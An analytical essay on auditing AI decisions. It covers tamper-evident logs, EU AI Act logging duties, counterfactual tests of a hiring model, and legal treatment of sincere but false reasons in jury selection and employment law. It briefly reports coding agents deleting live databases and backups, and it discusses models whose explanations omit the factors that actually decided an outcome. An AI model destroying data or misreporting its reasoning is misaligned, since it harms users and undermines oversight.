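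The company also has to protect the trail from later changes. Cochran and colleagues found that witnesses' memories shifted towards altered versions of their own statements, so a corrupted record can also damage testimony. One common safeguard is to give each entry a cryptographic fingerprint, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes its fingerprint and every later one, so an outside auditor who holds a recent fingerprint can detect the change.

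This shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the auditor received the fingerprint, not that the entry was true or that the system recorded everything. The log should also be stored where the agent can't reach it. At PocketOS, the call that deleted the database also made its ordinary backups unavailable, and a log on the same volume might have disappeared too.

Aircraft accident investigators have long treated recordings and testimony as separate kinds of evidence. A flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder captures what the crew say. Surviving pilots can tell investigators what they were trying to do and suggest where to look, but investigators compare their accounts with the recordings.

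In 1988, an Airbus A320 crashed into trees during a low pass at an air show in Habsheim, France. The captain, Michel Asseline, said he had believed he was at about 100 feet. The flight data put the aircraft at about 30 feet, which contradicts him about the height, but he may still have been truthful about what he believed. Asseline and his supporters also alleged that someone had tampered with or replaced the recorders. The French courts did not accept this, but the recorders had spent several days outside judicial custody, which helped prolong the dispute for years.

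Railway's record of the deletion request resembles flight data because a separate system made it. A chain of thought is more like the crew's conversation. It is more useful than a later interview because the model writes it at the time, but it still comes from the model.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will require some of this logging, but the duties don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used to screen job applicants. The main rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, is that these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

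Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that put a system on the market under their own name, to keep the logs they control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them, entering into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). As the law stands in December 2026, the official text on EUR-Lex gives two starting dates:

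- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their role in regulated products, such as medical devices

A system on the market before its date will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

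As the appliedAI Institute notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data most systems must log. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 12 requires logs to include at least the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A hiring company might therefore meet the logging duty without keeping the model's exact instructions or any chain of thought.

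Six months may also be too short. If Amina learns in the eighth month that other applicants with names like hers were rejected, the company may already have lawfully deleted the logs. The amending law lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to retain data, but that helps only if the order comes before the logs are deleted. Coding agents like the ones that deleted Lemkin's and Crane's data aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably wouldn't cover them.

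### Measuring what changed the decision

Even a complete log of Amina's rejection wouldn't show whether her name changed the outcome. The company has to run a counterfactual test to find that out.

Suppose applicants complain that the screening model penalises career gaps. The company takes 1,000 applications and makes two versions of each, identical except that one includes a year out of work. It runs both versions through the same model with the same settings. The gap turns 120 acceptances into rejections and 20 rejections into acceptances. The other 860 applications get the same decision both times. The net effect is:

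net effect = (acceptances lost − acceptances gained) ÷ number of applications

= (120 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 0.10

The gap therefore lowers the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points. Another sample of 1,000 applications would give a slightly different figure. Because each application serves as its own comparison, the standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is:

standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² ÷ number) ÷ number

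= √(140 − 10) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0114

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7.8 to 12.2 points, well above zero.

Next, the company reads the model's explanations for the 120 rejections caused by adding the gap. Six mention the gap, a disclosure rate of 5%. With so few cases, the interval is fairly wide, at roughly 2% to 11%, but the rate is clearly low. An applicant who relied on these explanations would rarely learn that the gap had mattered.

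The company should decide in advance what counts as a mention. "Too little recent experience" might be an indirect reference to the gap, and hint tests have shown that a disclosure rate can depend heavily on the judge. The company should also count how often explanations mention the gap when the applicant would have been rejected without it. If that rate is also 5%, an applicant can't infer from a mention whether the gap decided the outcome.

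*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, by Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), distinguishes "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not credit-worthy?" A counterfactual test answers the first question. It can show that the model penalises career gaps, but the company would need evidence about employees' later work to know whether gaps predict job performance.

### Why the company should also change nothing

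A language model can accept an application on one run and reject it on the next by chance. The company should therefore also run the version without the gap twice and count how many decisions change.

Suppose that rerunning the unchanged applications turns about 25 acceptances into rejections and about 25 rejections into acceptances. These changes cancel out, so the 10-point estimate stands. But the apparent benefit of a gap to 20 applicants now looks like random variation. About 25 of the 120 applicants who seemed to lose out might also have been rejected on a second run without the gap, which leaves roughly 95 rejections due to the gap. If all six mentions were among them, the disclosure rate would be about 6%.

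The company still wouldn't know which 95 applicants they were. To investigate one person's case, it can run each version of her application many times. If the model accepts the version without a gap 90 times out of 100 and the version with a gap 30 times, the company has strong evidence that the gap cut her chance of acceptance from about 90% to about 30%.

The company could reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, but then it would be testing different settings from those that produced the original decisions. Repeated runs at the original settings are more informative.

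### Where these tests fall short

A realistic change is often hard to make. Removing a year out of work leaves a hole in the applicant's history that something else has to fill. If her previous job lasts a year longer, she also gains experience, and if she graduates a year later, she may seem younger. The company can test both versions and check whether the results agree. It should also avoid implausible applications, such as a 23-year-old with fifteen years' experience, because the model may react to the oddity.

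Factors can also work together. An average effect of 10 points might mean that career gaps carry a 20-point penalty for women and none for men, if the sample has equal numbers of each. To find out, the company needs four versions of every application, one for each combination of sex and gap. Ten such factors would have 1,024 combinations. A test can also miss a real influence. If an application has both a career gap and a weak reference, and either is enough for rejection, removing only one won't change the decision.

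A decision may have several valid explanations, and presenting one as *the* reason can be misleading. Martens and colleagues warn that some explanation tools, run twice on the same model and data, can identify different factors as important. They also give the example of a credit decision explained by "employment stability" when the model never used that factor. They fear that such explanations create an illusion of accountability.

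Developers update and withdraw models, sometimes within months. If the version that rejected Amina is no longer available, testing its replacement may show whether the company has a problem now but is weak evidence about her case. The company could ask its supplier to keep old versions available for as long as applicants can bring complaints.

Agents are harder to rerun because they act on the world. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database, and investigators should not risk another to test whether it would do so again. They would need a disconnected copy of the system, in which software replays the tool results from the log. If they change an instruction, the agent may take an action that has no result in the log. They would then have to simulate the result, and the agent might respond differently to a poor simulation than to the real result.

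Keeping all this material creates privacy risks. Applications can reveal illnesses, pregnancies and time in prison, often as the reason for a career gap, and a longer audit trail exposes more people if it leaks. Tests for discrimination may require even more sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow companies to use such data to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including artificial data, wouldn't work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

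Testing one factor on 1,000 applications takes 3,000 runs, because each application is run once as submitted, once again unchanged, and once with the factor altered. That may be cheap for a model that reads a CV in seconds but very expensive for an agent that works for hours, so companies will usually have to choose which factors to test. The model's own explanations are a poor basis for that choice, so the company should also test the factors that applicants complain about and those that the law forbids the company to consider.

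## Whether AI explanations should meet a higher standard than human ones

When Ruth chose between Daniel and Amina, the company accepted her one-sentence explanation about references, which was false, and nobody asked for thousands of test runs to check it. If people's explanations are as unreliable as a model's, it is hard to see why only the model's should have to pass such tests.

According to one argument, people are as opaque as AI systems, so both should meet the same standard of explanation. Peters (2022) calls this the equal opacity argument in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*.

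### The equal opacity argument

The best-known version comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They were responding to proposals such as one from a House of Lords committee, which wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in fields like medicine and law, even at some cost in accuracy. Their argument can be set out in steps:

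1. People often don't know what caused their decisions, and may construct their reasons afterwards.
2. Courts, employers and the public accept those reasons as good enough.
3. AI systems can supply explanations of the same kind that are at least as accurate.
4. The amount of explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
5. AI systems should therefore not have to meet a higher standard than people making the same decisions.

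Zerilli and colleagues think an AI system should explain its decisions by giving reasons, as people do. They describe Mary, who stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Someone who asks why she stayed in doesn't want an account of her neurons. Similarly, the explanation from an insurer's model might be that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

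Much of their evidence for the first step concerns bias. They cite a review that found prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, and research on anchoring, in which an arbitrary starting number shifts people's estimates towards it. These findings show that irrelevant information influences judgement, but a biased judge might still know this and admit it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses evidence that bears more directly on self-explanation, including choice blindness, in which people defend choices they did not make.

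None of this shows that people and AI systems are equally opaque. Peters points out that Zerilli and colleagues go from the claim that people are often mistaken about their motives to the conclusion that human decisions are no more transparent than those of AI systems. Morris and colleagues found that renters described their own priorities quite accurately, which is hard to reconcile with such a broad conclusion.

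Even if the argument succeeds, it only requires the two standards to match. The company could satisfy it by asking more of Ruth.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters mainly objects that the argument treats a stated reason only as a report about the past, when it can also be a commitment. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of relevant experience. If she hires a person with even less experience the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. People learn to expect such criticism, so they tend to make their later decisions match what they have said. Peters calls this the regulative function of giving reasons.

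Giving a reason can shape later decisions even when the reason was a confabulation. References did not decide between Daniel and Amina, but if Ruth takes her own statement seriously, they may decide the next appointment, and an applicant who believed her would know what to work on. As evidence, Peters cites the reversed survey answers, which shifted people's political opinions most when people had given reasons for those answers.

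The AI explanation tools that Peters discusses don't work this way. One of them, LIME, slightly varies the inputs to a complex model and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simpler model yields a list of factors that seem to matter, but it doesn't affect the complex model's later decisions. Peters imagines a system that relies on ethnicity to predict reoffending, while the explanation tool cites age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas an official who wrongly claimed to rely on age could start doing so.

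Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions, and accepts that people can fail to act on their reasons. Peters argues that people usually do act on their reasons, since accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. This is weak evidence because few people can compare one decision with the next; Amina, for example, saw only her own rejection.

Ruth could also appear to keep her word while reading references more generously when she likes an applicant's name. A more specific commitment, such as requiring two years of payroll experience, would make this harder.

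Peters's second argument is about expert intuition. A doctor may be unable to explain a hunch that grew out of rules she once learned and consciously applied. Her hunch has a respectable origin, even though she has forgotten it. But prejudice can become habitual in the same way, as Peters acknowledges, so someone still has to check which habits the doctor has acquired.

### Does expecting to justify a decision improve it?

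If people try to act consistently with the reasons they give, expecting to explain a decision should affect how they make it. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades and found that it depends heavily on the circumstances.

In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, people read evidence about a murder case. The evidence they read first influenced their judgements too much, unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify those judgements. Telling them after they had read the evidence didn't help.

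Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically if they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how people reach their decisions. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, and those who have already made up their minds tend to defend their decision. Amina asked Ruth for a reason only after Ruth had chosen Daniel, when the question was least likely to improve Ruth's thinking.

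Accountability can also distort what people pay attention to. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which advertising agency staff discussed advertising copy. Accountability sometimes encouraged them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. References are a very acceptable topic in a hiring meeting, so pressure to justify herself might make Ruth mention them more without giving them more weight.

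What people have to answer for also matters. Under process accountability, Ruth would have to justify how she compared the candidates, whereas under outcome accountability, the company would judge her by how well Daniel did the job. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) review experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability, but also warn of blind spots in this research.

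One limit is the difficulty of the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people combined several pieces of information into a judgement. Process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, but not in more complex ones, where the pieces have to be interpreted together. Hiring is often complex in this way, since what six months in a job means depends on whether the CV is a student's or a manager's. In a later ten-month forecasting tournament, people who had to answer for their accuracy outperformed people who had to answer for their methods, although the second group shared knowledge more effectively.

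These studies give Peters some support, because they show that having to answer for a decision can change how people make it. But they measured the quality of people's judgements, not whether people correctly explained what caused them. Ruth might choose better under scrutiny and still be wrong about why she made her choice.

### Whether language models can commit themselves

LIME explains decisions made by a separate model, whereas a chatbot can produce both the decision and the explanation. Suppose the screening model gives weak references as its reason for rejecting Amina, and the manager then pastes ten more applications into the same conversation. That explanation remains in the model's input, so it may lead the model to give references more weight, especially since models tend to stick to answers marked as their own. A stated reason can therefore influence later decisions within a conversation,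 somewhat as it does in people.

The reason a model gives for a decision normally influences its later answers only within the same conversation. If the next applicant gets a new session, the model has the same parameters and instructions but no record of the reason it gave for rejecting Amina. Some systems carry notes from one session to another, but the reason can affect later sessions only if the notes include it.

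The company could instruct the model to give references the most weight, or pay the developer to train it to do so. Either way, people would be holding the model to its stated reason. They would also have to test whether the change worked, because a model can cite references in every explanation while its decisions still depend on names.

Developers can also train a model to report its priorities more accurately, as Plunkett and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This brings the model's explanations closer to how it decides, whereas the commitments Peters describes change later decisions to match an earlier explanation. Either approach would make explanations a better guide to later decisions.

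Reading explanations one at a time won't reveal whether they guide later decisions. *Explainability Through Systematicity* argues that a model should have a principled justification for each output, and that these justifications should fit together and rest on as few principles as possible. A model might reject Amina because experience matters more than qualifications, then reject someone else because qualifications matter more. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but an auditor who read both would doubt that either described a settled policy.

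A model is easier to hold to account than Ruth in one respect. Ruth may be stricter on Friday than on Monday, but a model's parameters usually stay the same from one applicant to the next, so what the company learns by testing it remains useful until someone changes the model or its instructions.

### Appeals, committees and published reasons

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that comparisons between minds and neural networks overlook the fact that important human decisions rarely rest on one person's word. Judges publish their reasons, higher courts review them, and scientists submit their work to peer review. According to Peters, Maclure thinks such institutions may make up for the limitations of individual minds. On this view, an organisation that automates important decisions should have to show that it can explain and justify them.

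*Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* makes a similar point about solicitors. Clients often accept legal advice without hearing everything that went into it, but the solicitor works under professional rules and must be prepared to justify the advice if required.

People also know a lot about how other people go wrong. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that knowledge of social norms makes human decisions easier to understand, even when the decision-maker can't explain them. Amina could suspect that her name had counted against her, and look for evidence, without Ruth's help.

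Zerilli and colleagues doubt that institutions correct errors as much as people suppose. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, and litigants often need permission to appeal. They also cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues as a sign that groups can accept bad reasons. People were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person gave a reason, even one as empty as having to make copies. The experiment is weak evidence about appeal panels, because the empty reason worked only for small requests and, as Zerilli and colleagues note, a queue is not a high-level committee.

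A more serious problem is that reviewers may check whether a stated reason is good without checking whether it caused the decision. If Amina appealed, a panel might compare the references, decide that Daniel's were slightly better and uphold the decision, giving Ruth's confabulation official backing. To discover the name's role, the panel would have to examine Ruth's other decisions or ask someone to reassess a set of applications with the names removed.

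Zerilli and colleagues also object that it is unfair to compare a group of people with a single machine. They are right, since auditors and appeal panels can review a model's decisions too. *Justifiability and AI* suggests that for some decisions people could apply for a justification, much as they apply for an appeal, instead of receiving one automatically. So the institutional reply doesn't show that a model must explain itself better than Ruth does. But if a company replaces Ruth with a model and also abolishes appeals, it has removed one of the safeguards that made her opacity tolerable and needs to provide another.

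### Arguments for a double standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) give two arguments for holding AI explanations to a higher standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. One starts from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 Max misreported the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system that relied heavily on this sensor pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that one bad sensor could have this effect. An explanation that the system "believed" the nose was too high would leave this out.

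Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that some AI decisions need an explanation of the system's design as well as its apparent reasons. Human behaviour can need such an explanation too, for example when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But scientists can seldom trace a decision through a brain, whereas developers can inspect and change an algorithm, and this ability also makes them more responsible for what it does. The higher standard for AI is a default that applies where a design explanation is feasible at reasonable cost. Other considerations can override it, for example if applying it would mean losing a powerful but opaque system that could lead to a breakthrough.

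The feasibility condition is hard to meet for language models. Engineers wrote the aircraft system's rules, but nobody wrote the rules a language model uses to rank applicants, and researchers can trace only a small part of how it reaches an answer. Developers can't be required to give an explanation they don't have. But they can let the company rerun the model with a different name on the application, a test the company can't run on Ruth. The argument therefore supports more testing of AI better than it supports fuller explanations from it.

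Their other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes, which are systems whose internal "reasons" people cannot understand. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of a pixel. One of the features that decides whether it reports a dog might be:

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. A tool like LIME might offer an approximation in plain words, but nobody could verify that it matched the feature. Günther and Kasirzadeh think only a design explanation will do in such cases, at least until better tools exist. They don't extend the argument to systems such as logic-based chess programs, whose moves people can predict by attributing beliefs and goals to them.

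A defender of equal standards can reply that people can't describe the features they use to recognise a dog either. The insured driver wants to know whether driving less at night would get her a cheaper policy, and the insurer can find out by changing that input. She doesn't need to understand the model's internal features. Günther and Kasirzadeh warn that a change that matters in one case may not matter in the next. This objection is strong against explanations that cite single pixels, but weaker against those that cite night driving or an applicant's name, because people understand these factors and can test them across many cases.

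In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that people are just as opaque as AI, but denies that this justifies a single standard. The hidden processes behind people's decisions evolved slowly and are broadly similar from person to person, so others have some idea what to expect. AI systems differ more from one another, change quickly, and may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. An AI system's explanation could therefore conceal something much stranger than an equally incomplete human one.

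Zerilli and colleagues could accept much of this without giving up their principle. They already think the standard should rise with the stakes, and an unfamiliar risk is a reason to treat the stakes as higher. Hill would also refuse to entrust decisions to people whose hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable as those of AI. In practice, under both views, a screening model would often have to meet a higher standard than Ruth. If hundreds of companies use the same model, its errors affect many more people than hers do. Zerilli and colleagues also concede that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

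### What would help settle the disagreement

Further debate may not bring agreement. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI needs to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

How much explanation people want from AI depends on the use, so surveying the public won't settle whether AI explanations should meet a higher standard than human ones. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that members of citizens' juries saw little need for an AI system to explain a stroke diagnosis, since such explanations weren't part of normal practice. They put more emphasis on explanations in non-medical cases, where these could show people how to improve their prospects. People may also expect too little of human decision-makers. Emma Young (2022)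 reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who suggest that we worry more about algorithms because we wrongly believe we understand how people decide.

Part of the dispute is empirical. In 2022, Peters knew of no study that had directly compared how well human and AI explanations predict decisions. Separate studies of people and models don't provide that comparison, because their tasks differ. Morris and colleagues asked people about attributes listed on a screen, while most hint tests measure whether a model mentions a hint planted in an exam question.

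In a fairer comparison, recruiters and a model would judge the same job applications. After the first batch, researchers would ask each what had mattered most and use the answers to predict the decisions in a second batch. Outsiders would predict the same decisions after seeing only the first batch of applications and the decisions made on them. If the outsiders were just as accurate, the explanations would not have improved the predictions.

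The same experiment could test whether people regulate themselves by their reasons. All the recruiters would state their reasons, but the researchers would tell a randomly chosen half that a colleague would later hold them to those reasons. Suppose the stated reasons correctly predicted 78% of later decisions in this half and 70% in the other. The 8-percentage-point difference would be an estimate of how much social pressure strengthens the commitment. The model would judge the second batch in the same conversation, in a new one, and in a new one that included its earlier reasons.

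A false reason can still predict decisions well, so some applications in the second batch would need to separate factors that usually go together. In Peters's example, age predicts many of the decisions of a system that actually uses ethnicity. If applicants with names like Daniel's also had better references, the references would predict Ruth's choices even if she had ignored them. The researchers could reveal this by swapping the names and keeping the references the same.

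If the recruiters' reasons predicted their decisions better than the model's reasons predicted its own, the company would have grounds to give Ruth's account more weight than the model's, at least in hiring. If the model's reasons were equally predictive, that result would supply the evidence the equal opacity argument now lacks. The company would still have to decide whether to test the model less or check Ruth's decisions more.

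## How law treats reasons that are sincere but wrong

Courts can't rerun a person's decision with one factor changed, so judges have found other ways to deal with reasons they doubt. Some legal tests depend on whether the speaker is honest, and others on how a decision looks, whom it affects, or when someone gave the reason for it. A confabulated reason can pass one test and fail another.

### Honest prosecutors and biased strikes

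In most American trials, each side's lawyers can use peremptory strikes to remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. At the burglary trial of James Batson, a Black man in Kentucky, the prosecutor used his strikes to remove all four Black people in the pool. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race, and set out a test for suspicious strikes. The defence first points to facts that suggest discrimination. The prosecutor must then give a neutral reason connected with the case, and the judge decides whether the defence has proved purposeful discrimination.

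Prosecutors can't meet this demand just by claiming good faith, but the reason they give doesn't have to be a good one. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a Black man from the jury because his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard looked suspicious. A federal appeals court rejected this reason as irrelevant to the man's ability to serve. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a neutral reason need not be persuasive or even plausible, and that the judge must finally decide whether the reason is genuine, not whether it is reasonable. A judge may take a far-fetched reason as a sign of lying, but the burden of proof stays with the side that objects to the strike.

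"Genuine" could mean that the prosecutor believes the reason, or that the reason produced the strike. A confabulator's reason is genuine only in the first sense, while a liar's is genuine in neither. Trial judges can assess belief much more easily than causation, because they can watch the prosecutor answer. In *Batson*, the Court expected their findings to depend largely on credibility and told appeal courts to defer to them. If a prosecutor sincerely misreports his reasons, courts are therefore likely to uphold the strike.

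Justice Thurgood Marshall described this problem in a separate opinion in *Batson*. He quoted an earlier judge's remark that a lawyer "may lie to himself" to convince himself that his motives are legal. Unconscious racism, Marshall wrote, might lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant" when he would not see a white juror that way for the same behavior. The judge might accept the description for the same reason. Marshall concluded that only abolishing peremptory strikes would end the discrimination.

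Judges have one method that works even when a lawyer is sincere, which is to compare the jurors the lawyer struck with those the lawyer kept. Terry Pitchford's lawyers wanted to make this comparison at his murder trial in Mississippi, where the prosecutor had struck four of the five Black potential jurors. The prosecutor said that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent offences, and the fourth was a young, unmarried father like Pitchford. The trial judge called each reason race-neutral and moved on. Pitchford later argued that the prosecutor had kept white jurors in similar circumstances.

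In May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) that the trial judge had left out the essential last stage by never deciding whether the reasons were pretexts. According to The Washington Times (2026), the majority opinion described pretextual reasons as ones that "were not the actual reasons". Read literally, this would cover a confabulated reason as well as a lie. But the case was about a missing procedural stage, not unconscious bias, and the defence must still prove purposeful discrimination.

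Objections under this test rarely succeed on appeal. Appellate Defenders, Inc.'s *New Law Redefines Peremptory Challenge Procedures AB 3070 To Eradicate Implicit Bias* (2021) reports that California's appeal courts found error in 2.6% of such cases between 2006 and 2018. We can't infer from this figure how many of the other strikes were biased, since some objections must have been unfounded.

None of these opinions deals with language models, but a prosecutor could likely get past the second stage with a chatbot's help, since a chatbot could supply a neutral reason for striking almost anyone. If it came out that the prosecutor had asked for the reason after deciding, the judge should reject it as a pretext. The case would be harder if a model had recommended the strike. The prosecutor could honestly repeat the model's explanation, so his demeanor wouldn't help the judge decide whether it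 was true.

### Washington's objective observer

Washington State's supreme court adopted a different test in 2018. Under General Rule 37 (Washington Courts, *GR 37 Jury Selection*), a lawyer must still give reasons for a strike if someone objects to it. But the judge must refuse the strike if "an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it, even without finding that anyone meant to discriminate. The rule defines this observer as someone who knows that both unconscious bias and deliberate discrimination have kept people off juries in Washington.

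The judge looks at conduct that others can check, such as whether the lawyer questioned the juror about the supposed concern and whether the lawyer kept other jurors who gave similar answers. The judge also considers whether the lawyer struck members of one group disproportionately, in this case or earlier ones.

Judges must also presume that certain reasons are invalid because lawyers have historically used them to exclude people by race. These reasons include having had contact with the police, distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighbourhood, and not being a native English speaker. A lawyer who wants to rely on a juror's body language, inattention or attitude must give notice so that the judge and the opposing lawyer can look for themselves. If neither corroborates the behaviour, the reason fails. Marshall's prosecutor could sincerely believe that the juror was "sullen" and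 still lose the strike.

An exchange quoted by FindLaw shows how these presumptions change the argument. A prosecutor gave several reasons for striking a Korean-born woman from the jury and told the judge that all of them were race-neutral. Under *Batson*, that might have been enough to reach the last stage. The defence replied that one of the reasons, a criminal accusation against a male relative, was presumptively invalid. The trial judge allowed the strike, but the state supreme court reversed in *State v. Tesfasilasye* (González, 2022).

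Appeal courts in Washington also review these strikes afresh. Casemine's *State v. Bell* summarises a 2025 ruling in which the court gave no deference to a trial judge's informal findings about a juror's demeanour and required automatic reversal for a violation of the rule. Fresh review makes sense if the test is how a strike would look to an informed observer, since a trial judge is no better placed than an appeal court to assess that. Deference is easier to defend under *Batson*, where the prosecutor's honesty is at issue.

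The presumptions have limits. *State v. Hogan* (Gordon McCloud, 2026) concerned a prosecutor's strike of a white juror who had criticised the police and the criminal justice system. The court ignored the prosecutor's claims about the juror's demeanour because nobody had followed the procedure for verifying them. The prosecutor's other reason, the juror's distrust of the system, was presumptively invalid, but the court held that a lawyer can rebut this presumption. It also held that the rule protects jurors from bias based on their own race, not the defendant's. Three jurors with strong opinions about the police or the justice system served on the jury. Looking at the questioning as a whole, the court decided that an observer could not see race as a factor in the strike.

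Confabulation makes it hard to discover what caused a strike, or whether the lawyer knows. General Rule 37 doesn't require the judge to discover either. But because "could" is a low threshold, a judge may refuse a strike that had nothing to do with race. That does fairly little harm in jury selection, where a mistake usually seats a juror who was qualified anyway. A similar rule for hiring would be harder to justify. If a tribunal overturned Ruth's decision because a name could have influenced it, Daniel might lose a job he deserved.

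### Effects and objections

There is little evidence about what the rule has achieved. Mestre (2023), a thesis summary, compares jury trials in King County, Washington, before and after the rule took effect. In trials of minority defendants, the minority share of juries rose by 13.83 percentage points. These defendants' conviction rate fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The increase is large, but the rule may not account for all of it. The data run from 2016 to 2022, so they include the pandemic, which disrupted jury trials. Mestre also wrongly describes the rule as a limit on the number of strikes. The comparison group for conviction rates was Maricopa County, Arizona, but Arizona abolished peremptory strikes at the start of 2022, before the study period ended.

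When the court adopted the rule, Justice Madsen objected that its lists of suspect reasons were both too broad and too narrow, as Washington State Register's *WSR 18-09-035* (2018) records. A prosecutor may have a good reason to worry about a juror who distrusts the police if the case depends on an officer's word. A lawyer who has read the lists can also choose a reason that isn't on them, and so could a language model if its instructions included the lists. Comparing the jurors the lawyer struck with those the lawyer kept is a better safeguard, because rewording a reason doesn't change who was removed.

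The Federalist Society's *Washington Supreme Court Expands Batson Test Limits Peremptory Strikes* criticises the court for relying, in a related case, on an advocacy group's report for its claims about unconscious bias and citing no empirical studies directly. This is a fair complaint, especially since the best-known hiring experiment on shifting criteria did not replicate. But the rule can be justified without showing that unconscious bias explains most strikes, as long as some lawyers misreport their motives and judges can't tell which ones do.

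Arizona's court went further than Washington's by abolishing peremptory strikes. *The End of Batson?* (Frampton and Osowski, 2024) found that many of the people behind abolition regarded reforms aimed at implicit bias as "too woke". Abolition offered an alternative, because without the strikes nobody had to examine a lawyer's mind for bias.

Abolishing peremptory challenges may only move the problem. Harawa (2025), in *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives*, points out that lawyers can still ask a judge to remove a juror for a stated cause, such as bias, and that prosecutors have used these challenges disproportionately against people of colour too. Defendants would also lose a way to remove jurors they reasonably believe are biased against them. The problem could move in a similar way within a company. If Ruth's employer required her to get approval before rejecting finalists, her reaction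 to names might instead affect whom she interviewed.

### False reasons at work

The Supreme Court modelled parts of *Batson* on employment cases. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, a rejected applicant can present facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, and the applicant can try to show that the reason is a pretext.

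Proving that an employer's stated reason is false helps an employee's discrimination claim but doesn't guarantee success. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a halfway house had demoted and then dismissed Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander. The trial judge did not believe the employer's reasons, but thought personal hostility might explain the dismissal as well as race could. The Supreme Court held that a court that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Court confirmed that a false reason, together with the employee's initial evidence, can be enough to support a verdict.

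Suppose Ruth's company is American, and Amina's name put Ruth off because of the ethnic origin it suggested. Amina shows that her references were better than Daniel's. A jury could infer that the references weren't Ruth's real reason, and from that infer discrimination. It could also decide that Ruth honestly misjudged the references. Many federal appeals courts hold that an employer who acted on an honest but mistaken belief has not given a pretext.

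This protection suits someone who misreads a CV, but it fits Ruth badly, because her mistake is about her own motive. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a federal appeals court held that Title VII covers evaluations distorted by stereotypes, whether conscious or unthinking, because the statute forbids treating someone worse "because of" race. On that reading, Ruth's sincerity is no defence. In practice, though, a jury that finds her honest may not consider whether she was right about her motive.

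Disparate-impact claims do not depend on the employer's motive. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make them lawful. Congress wrote the principle into Title VII in 1991. If workers show that a particular practice has such an effect, the employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the workers can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

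In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves.

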